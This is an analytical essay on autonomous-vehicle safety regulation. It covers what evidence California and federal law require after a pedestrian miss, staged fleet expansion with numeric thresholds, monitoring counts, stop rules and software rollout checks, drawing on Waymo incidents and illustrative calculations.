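Suppose a robotaxi in California hits a road worker wearing reflective strips because it never detected the worker. The developer then says it has found and fixed the cause. The law requires only part of the evidence that would support this claim.

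| Evidence | Status in California and under US federal law |
|---|---|
| A crash report and stored sensor data | Required |
| A procedure for finding root causes and correcting them | Required in California's safety case |
| A description of the defect and remedy | Required if there is a recall |
| The cause of this particular crash | Required if the DMV or NHTSA asks |
| Proof that the fix works | Left to the regulator's judgement |
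| Review by outside experts | Left to the DMV's judgement |
| Written predictions, tested on new cases | Not required |
| Miss rates by clothing group, with upper confidence bounds | Not required |
| A comparison of whom the old and new software missed | Not required |

California's rules are strongest on record-keeping. They also require a company to have a procedure for root-cause analysis, but a good procedure can still produce a wrong explanation. For example, the developer might blame darkness when the cause was glare from a worker's reflective strips. A regulator who asked only for a cause and a remedy might accept that explanation and a fix that would not help the car detect the next worker.

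The European, British and Chinese rules give authorities more chances to ask for such evidence before approval, and an authority that runs its own tests relies less on the company's account. But none of these rules appears to require the last three items in the table either. Regulators in most of these places could request all three under existing powers, so the gap is partly due to what they choose to ask for.

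### Whether stricter proof would cost lives

Supporters of faster approval argue that every month of delay leaves more of the driving to people, who they say crash more often than automated vehicles. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs a House subcommittee, called automated vehicles "a tool to save lives by reducing human error" (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026).

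Waymo's record gives this argument some support. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. By the company's own benchmark, human drivers would have had about 34 crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance, while Waymo's cars would have had fewer than three at their average rate. Keeping the fleet off the road for those six months might have led to about 32 more of these crashes, or about six more using the lower human rate from the IIHS study. Both estimates assume that people would have driven the same miles instead.

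The argument is much weaker for a company without such a record. Suppose a newcomer's cars are either as safe as Waymo's or ten times as dangerous to pedestrians as human drivers. Compared with human drivers, the safe version would prevent about 0.3 injury crashes per million miles, and the dangerous version would cause about 3.1 more. On average, approving the cars would do more harm than good if the chance that they are dangerous is above about 9%. Meeting California's mileage requirement would be weak evidence of safety, because the dangerous version would have an 84% chance of driving 50,000 miles without injuring a pedestrian. Regulators could limit the harm by stopping the fleet after the first few injuries.

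Critics also object to who bears the risk. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and its owner earns the fare, but a road worker it fails to detect never agreed to the risk and may not benefit from the service. Supporters can reply that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted drivers either. However, a fault in a fleet's software affects every car that runs it, while a human driver's blind spot affects only one. If the fault involves reflective clothing, the workers who wear it face added risk each night, even if pedestrians as a whole are safer.

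How long stricter proof would delay deployment depends on what regulators demand. Requiring 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death would keep every new company off the road. Running 300 track tests with people-shaped dummies in varied reflective clothing would take about a week and could reveal a miss rate of several percent. A developer could report its encounters and misses for each clothing group even sooner if it has already counted them, and the regulator has good reason to wait if it hasn't.

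## Expanding the fleet in stages, and when to stop

A large fleet repeats a fault more often than a small one before engineers can correct it, even though the fault is no more likely per mile. A developer should therefore expand in stages, both in the number of cars and in the speeds, hours, weather and places in which they drive, and decide in advance what would make it stop.

### Why fleet size matters

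Suppose that once every 5 million miles, the software fails to detect a pedestrian and the car injures them. If each car drives 40,000 miles a year, 100 cars will average 0.8 of these failures a year, and 3,000 cars will average 24. The last column below assumes that engineers take 60 days to find the cause and install a fix, and that the cars keep driving during that time.

| Cars | Miles a year | Failures a year | Average time between failures | Failures during a 60-day fix |
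|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 million | 0.8 | 15 months | 0.1 |
| 500 | 20 million | 4 | 3 months | 0.7 |
| 3,000 | 120 million | 24 | 15 days | 4 |
| 20,000 | 800 million | 160 | 2 days | 26 |

The mileage per car is realistic. By NHTSA's figures, each Waymo car was driving about 34,000 miles a year in January 2026.

Even with the fault, the fleet of 100 cars has a 45% chance of driving for a year without a failure, so a clean year is weak evidence that 3,000 cars would be safe. Those 100 cars would need to drive for nearly four years to have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

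A developer can instead limit how often an undiscovered fault could repeat. If 100 cars drive 4 million miles without a failure, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is one per 1.33 million miles. Suppose the developer will accept, on average, no more than one repeat before it restricts the fleet. It can then run about 200 cars if it restricts them within 60 days of the first failure, or about 2,400 if it does so within five days. A developer that can restrict its cars quickly can therefore expand sooner, provided that someone notices the first failure.

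### A staged plan

The plan below is for an imaginary developer that can restrict its fleet within five days. The mileages come from the same calculation. A "serious miss" is one in which the car injured a pedestrian, or would have if nobody had intervened or jumped clear.

| Stage | Limits | Opens when | Closes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cars with safety drivers, throughout the planned area, up to 72 km/h | Simulation and track tests meet the requirement | A safety driver has to prevent a serious miss |
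| 2 | 20 driverless cars in a few districts, in dry daylight, up to 40 km/h | Stage 1 recordings show acceptable daylight miss rates for every clothing group | One serious miss |
| 3 | 100 cars, adding night and light rain, up to 55 km/h | 164,000 driverless miles without a serious miss, and acceptable night-time miss rates for every clothing group | One serious miss, or twice the usual rate of late detections in any group |
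| 4 | 500 cars across the city, adding heavier rain and thin fog, up to 72 km/h | 820,000 miles without a serious miss, and proof that the cars slow down when visibility falls | The same events, or a car that keeps its speed in thick fog |
| 5 | 3,000 cars, adding one new city or season at a time | 4.9 million miles without a serious miss, and local recordings that meet the requirement | The same events, but only for the conditions in which they happened |

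When an event closes a stage, the fleet goes back to the previous stage. Stage 5 is different because a fleet that large will eventually have a serious miss even if it meets its target. At the earlier example's rate of one collision per 100 million miles, 3,000 cars would have about 1.2 collisions a year.

Besides the mileage, each stage needs miss rates for the conditions it adds. Twenty cars could drive 164,000 miles in about 11 weeks, all in dry daylight, and the developer would learn nothing about how well they detect road workers at night. Within a stage, the developer should add night driving and rain some weeks apart, so that engineers can tell which one caused any rise in late detections.

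### How Waymo has expanded

Waymo generally takes a similar approach, starting with closed-course trials and then testing on public roads in phases (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). In August 2026 it announced that it would map Munich's streets and test there with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). It plans to start passenger service there in 2027 (Holt, *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*, 2026).

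Waymo's launch in Denver shows how the approach works with snow. The company had been there for about ten months by July 2026, when *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported that driverless rides were weeks away. Public rides began on 1 September, according to *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver* (Blyn, 2026). By then Waymo had tested through one Denver winter, which the local station Denver7 described as "not-so-snowy". Waymo replied that its cars had also driven through snow in other cities, such as Minneapolis, and that the whole fleet benefits from what one car learns.

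Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out four steps: study the types of snow, design a system that works across them, validate it, and expand under guidelines on when local conditions allow driving. By then, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, including regular driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Those miles are good evidence about grip and sensor cleaning but weaker evidence about detecting pedestrians, because few people walk in much of those areas.

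Waymo also argues that the system that drives in foggy San Francisco can drive in snowy Denver. Its sensor cleaning and experience with poor visibility may well carry over. But snow also changes the background behind a pedestrian, which made most cars do worse in the Canadian driver-assistance tests. Experts quoted in CBT News' *Waymo preps autonomous taxis for northeast winter conditions* say that comparing data from several sensors in winter weather can delay a car's reactions. A developer should therefore measure its cars' reaction times again in snow.

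Waymo's expansion is hardest to assess when several things change at once. According to a letter from Waymo to California's utilities commission, the state's DMV approved new territory in November 2025, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai, for both old and new areas. If a company introduces a new car and expands to new streets at the same time, engineers can't easily tell which change caused a rise in missed pedestrians. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

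Waymo plans to expand its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It does not appear to have published what evidence it would require before each expansion, or what events would lead it to reverse one.

### What to monitor

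Four counts can warn a developer of missed pedestrians before a collision does.

| Count | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Late detections | People the car tracked only after they were closer than the required distance | People it never tracked |
| Hard braking near people | Late detections, wrong predictions and people who stepped out suddenly | People the car didn't brake for |
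| Disagreement between sensors | People whom the lidar or radar picked up and the camera software missed | People whom every sensor missed |
| People found by re-examining recordings | Misses that the car did not notice | Recordings that the car has already deleted |

Each count needs an alarm level. Suppose a fleet normally has ten late detections a week in one clothing group, and the alarm goes off at 20. Chance alone will set it off about once in 290 weeks. If the true rate doubles, the alarm has a 53% chance of going off in the first week. But a developer that watches 50 groups this way will get a false alarm about every six weeks, so it should quickly check the recordings after an alarm before closing a stage.

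BMW monitors cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a team that works around the clock and reviews every case in which a car brings itself to a safe stop because it cannot continue. This catches problems that the car detects, but it would miss a drive in which the car failed to detect a pedestrian, because that failure would not trigger a stop.

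A second neural network can look for signs that the detector has missed something. *LFA* (2026) trains one on the detector's internal activity, using images in which at least one labelled object had no matching detection. Such a network could help choose recordings for review, but it learns what a miss looks like from the labels, so it gets no examples of people the labels also left out.

### Finding people the car never recorded

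If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but drives past safely, its list of tracked objects looks the same as on an empty street. Engineers need the raw sensor data to find the miss, and a car that saves data only after hard braking will have deleted it. The developer should also save data from ordinary driving at randomly chosen times. A 1% sample would measure common misses well, but even with 3,000 cars, it would capture the failure that occurs once in 5 million miles only about once every four years. To find rare failures, engineers have to search where misses are likely, such as near roadworks at night.

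They can then use information that the car did not have at the time. A slower, larger detector can examine the recording forwards and backwards. Another car may have passed the same spot a minute later and tracked the person. A few cars could carry infrared cameras, which do not depend on street lighting. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) used infrared images to label pedestrians in dark camera images, and detectors trained on those labels generally did better than detectors trained on labels made by people.

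People also overlook pedestrians when they check images. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) re-examined KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, and found 228 pedestrians missing from the original labels. Rechecking KITTI in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) cut the share of missing objects by 72%.

If two reviewers work separately, developers can estimate how many people both overlooked. Suppose one finds 40 missed pedestrians, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%, so the second reviewer's 30 are probably about 60% of all the missed pedestrians, which puts the total at about 50. Together they found 46, so both overlooked about four. As with two sensors, this works only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If both tend to overlook people in black coats, the true total is higher.

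People outside the company can report misses too. In Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, a pedestrian named Fowler says that in one week he recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that did not stop for him at a crossing. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. His videos show that the cars didn't yield, but not whether they detected him.

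### The San Francisco near miss

On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with her father, Ben Fisher. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Fisher saw a Waymo leave a stop sign and move into the junction as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to block the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. Waymo says the car had already stopped before he did this, and that its sensors had detected the pedestrians.

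Fisher agrees that the car seemed to detect them, because it displayed a signal that it was yielding. He did not wait to see whether it would stop. So the dispute is mainly about whether the car was already stopping for the girl or stopped because of the stroller.

The 4-metre gap fits both accounts. With a half-second reaction time and hard braking, a car travelling at up to about 17 km/h could have stopped within another 4 metres. So the car may well have been able to stop in time without Fisher's help, but the distance doesn't show that it would have.

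An outsider would need these records, all on one clock:

- Raw camera and lidar data from the stop sign until the car stood still, to show when the girl fell and when the stroller moved.
- The car's tracks, to show whether it kept a separate track of the girl on the ground. A track of her father would not be enough.
- The path it predicted for her and the path it planned for itself.
- Its brake commands and wheel speed, to show whether braking began before the stroller entered its path.
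- The software version, and any messages to or from remote staff.

If the car commanded a full stop before Fisher moved the stroller, Waymo is right. If the command came afterwards, engineers could replay the scene without the stroller to estimate what the car would have done. That estimate would be less certain because they would have to invent what Fisher did instead.

Fisher, his wife and a passenger in the car made reports to Waymo or to the city, and the police also received one. These reports do not give the family access to the data, and Waymo does not appear to have published it. After the Santa Monica collision, the NTSB had video evidence and the power to investigate. The California DMV's recording requirement applies to collisions, so the company may not have to keep any data from a near miss. A developer should save the raw data whenever someone reports a near miss, and let an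 independent reviewer examine it.

### Stop rules

A stop rule specifies an event and the restriction that follows it. The developer should write the rule before the event, when nobody is yet worried about a launch date or bad press. The examples below are illustrative.

| Event | Restriction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A serious miss with an unknown cause | No driverless trips in similar light, weather and road conditions | 1 hour |
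| A confirmed rise in late detections for one group | A speed from which the car can stop within its measured detection range | 1 day |
| A forecast of weather outside the cars' limits | No service in the affected area | Before it arrives |
| The same failure after an announced fix | Return to the previous stage | 1 day |

Companies do not usually work from fixed numbers. The testing specialists interviewed by Song and colleagues described basing decisions on requirements, data and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold. Judgement is still necessary for events that nobody foresaw. A written rule sets a minimum response, which managers can exceed but not quietly waive.

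Waymo's response to flooding in November 2026 shows why the deadline matters. It paused service in San Francisco on 18 November, but only after several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and blocked traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It then acted on a forecast and paused service across the whole Bay Area from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

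The duty safety officer should be able to restrict the fleet without a manager's approval, but restarting it should require a formal review. Outsiders also need a way to get the fleet restricted. The Austin school district had none when Waymo refused to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A developer could agree in advance that a request from a school district or fire service will trigger a temporary local restriction, followed by a review within days.

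Fleets can respond quickly when the rules require it. In California, local emergency officials can send a message closing an area to driverless cars, and the California DMV says companies must, within two minutes of the message, direct their cars to leave. Regulators' decisions take longer. Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and the state's freeway restriction on the company took effect six days later. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, covers about 2.6 million miles in six days and about 600 miles in two minutes.

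An instant halt can also be dangerous, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a crash or block an ambulance. Cars should usually stop accepting new trips first, slow down, and then finish their current trips or leave by a safe route.

### Rechecking each software update

An update that passes its regression tests should still reach the fleet gradually. First, the new software can run in the background while the old software drives, so engineers can compare which people each version detects. The new software can then drive 1% of the cars, then 10%, then all of them.

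Suppose the old software has one late detection per 10,000 miles, and the new version drives 40 cars out of 4,000. If the new version is equally good, engineers should expect about three late detections in a week. An alarm set at eight would go off by chance about 1% of the time, and would catch a tripled rate about two times in three. Over two weeks, an alarm set at 13 in total would catch it 91% of the time. This check is much faster than waiting for injuries, but it measures detection across all pedestrians together. If the new version were worse only at detecting children at night, comparing the two versions on recordings would show it sooner.

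The developer should keep the old version ready to reinstall and send the fleet back a stage if the update changes the sensors or replaces the detector. It should also repeat the tests from other seasons, because a fleet updated in July won't encounter pedestrians in winter coats until months after the trial has ended.

### Whether stopping too readily costs lives

The objection that delaying driverless cars leads to more deaths can also apply to stopping a fleet, even when the cars have a serious fault. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars normally matches Waymo's record, and a new fault adds one pedestrian injury crash per 5 million miles. The added crashes all happen near roadworks at night, where the cars do 5% of their driving. The table shows the expected pedestrian injury crashes in one week if people drive every mile the cars stop driving.

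| Response | Using Waymo's human benchmark | Using the human rate from the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving everywhere | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Stop the whole fleet | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Avoid roadworks at night | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Stopping the whole fleet would do more harm than leaving the fault in place if Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is right, but it would prevent injuries if the lower human rate is right. The narrow restriction is best with either figure, so the objection is a reason to make stop rules precise rather than to avoid them.

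Engineers can choose a narrow restriction only if they know which conditions cause the misses. After a single serious miss, they usually don't know that or how often the fault will recur. One event may be the first of 24 a year or of several hundred. The developer may then have to suspend driving in a wider range of conditions for a few days, search its recordings for similar misses, and resume driving in the conditions where the cars have had enough encounters with pedestrians to show that the fault is absent or rare.
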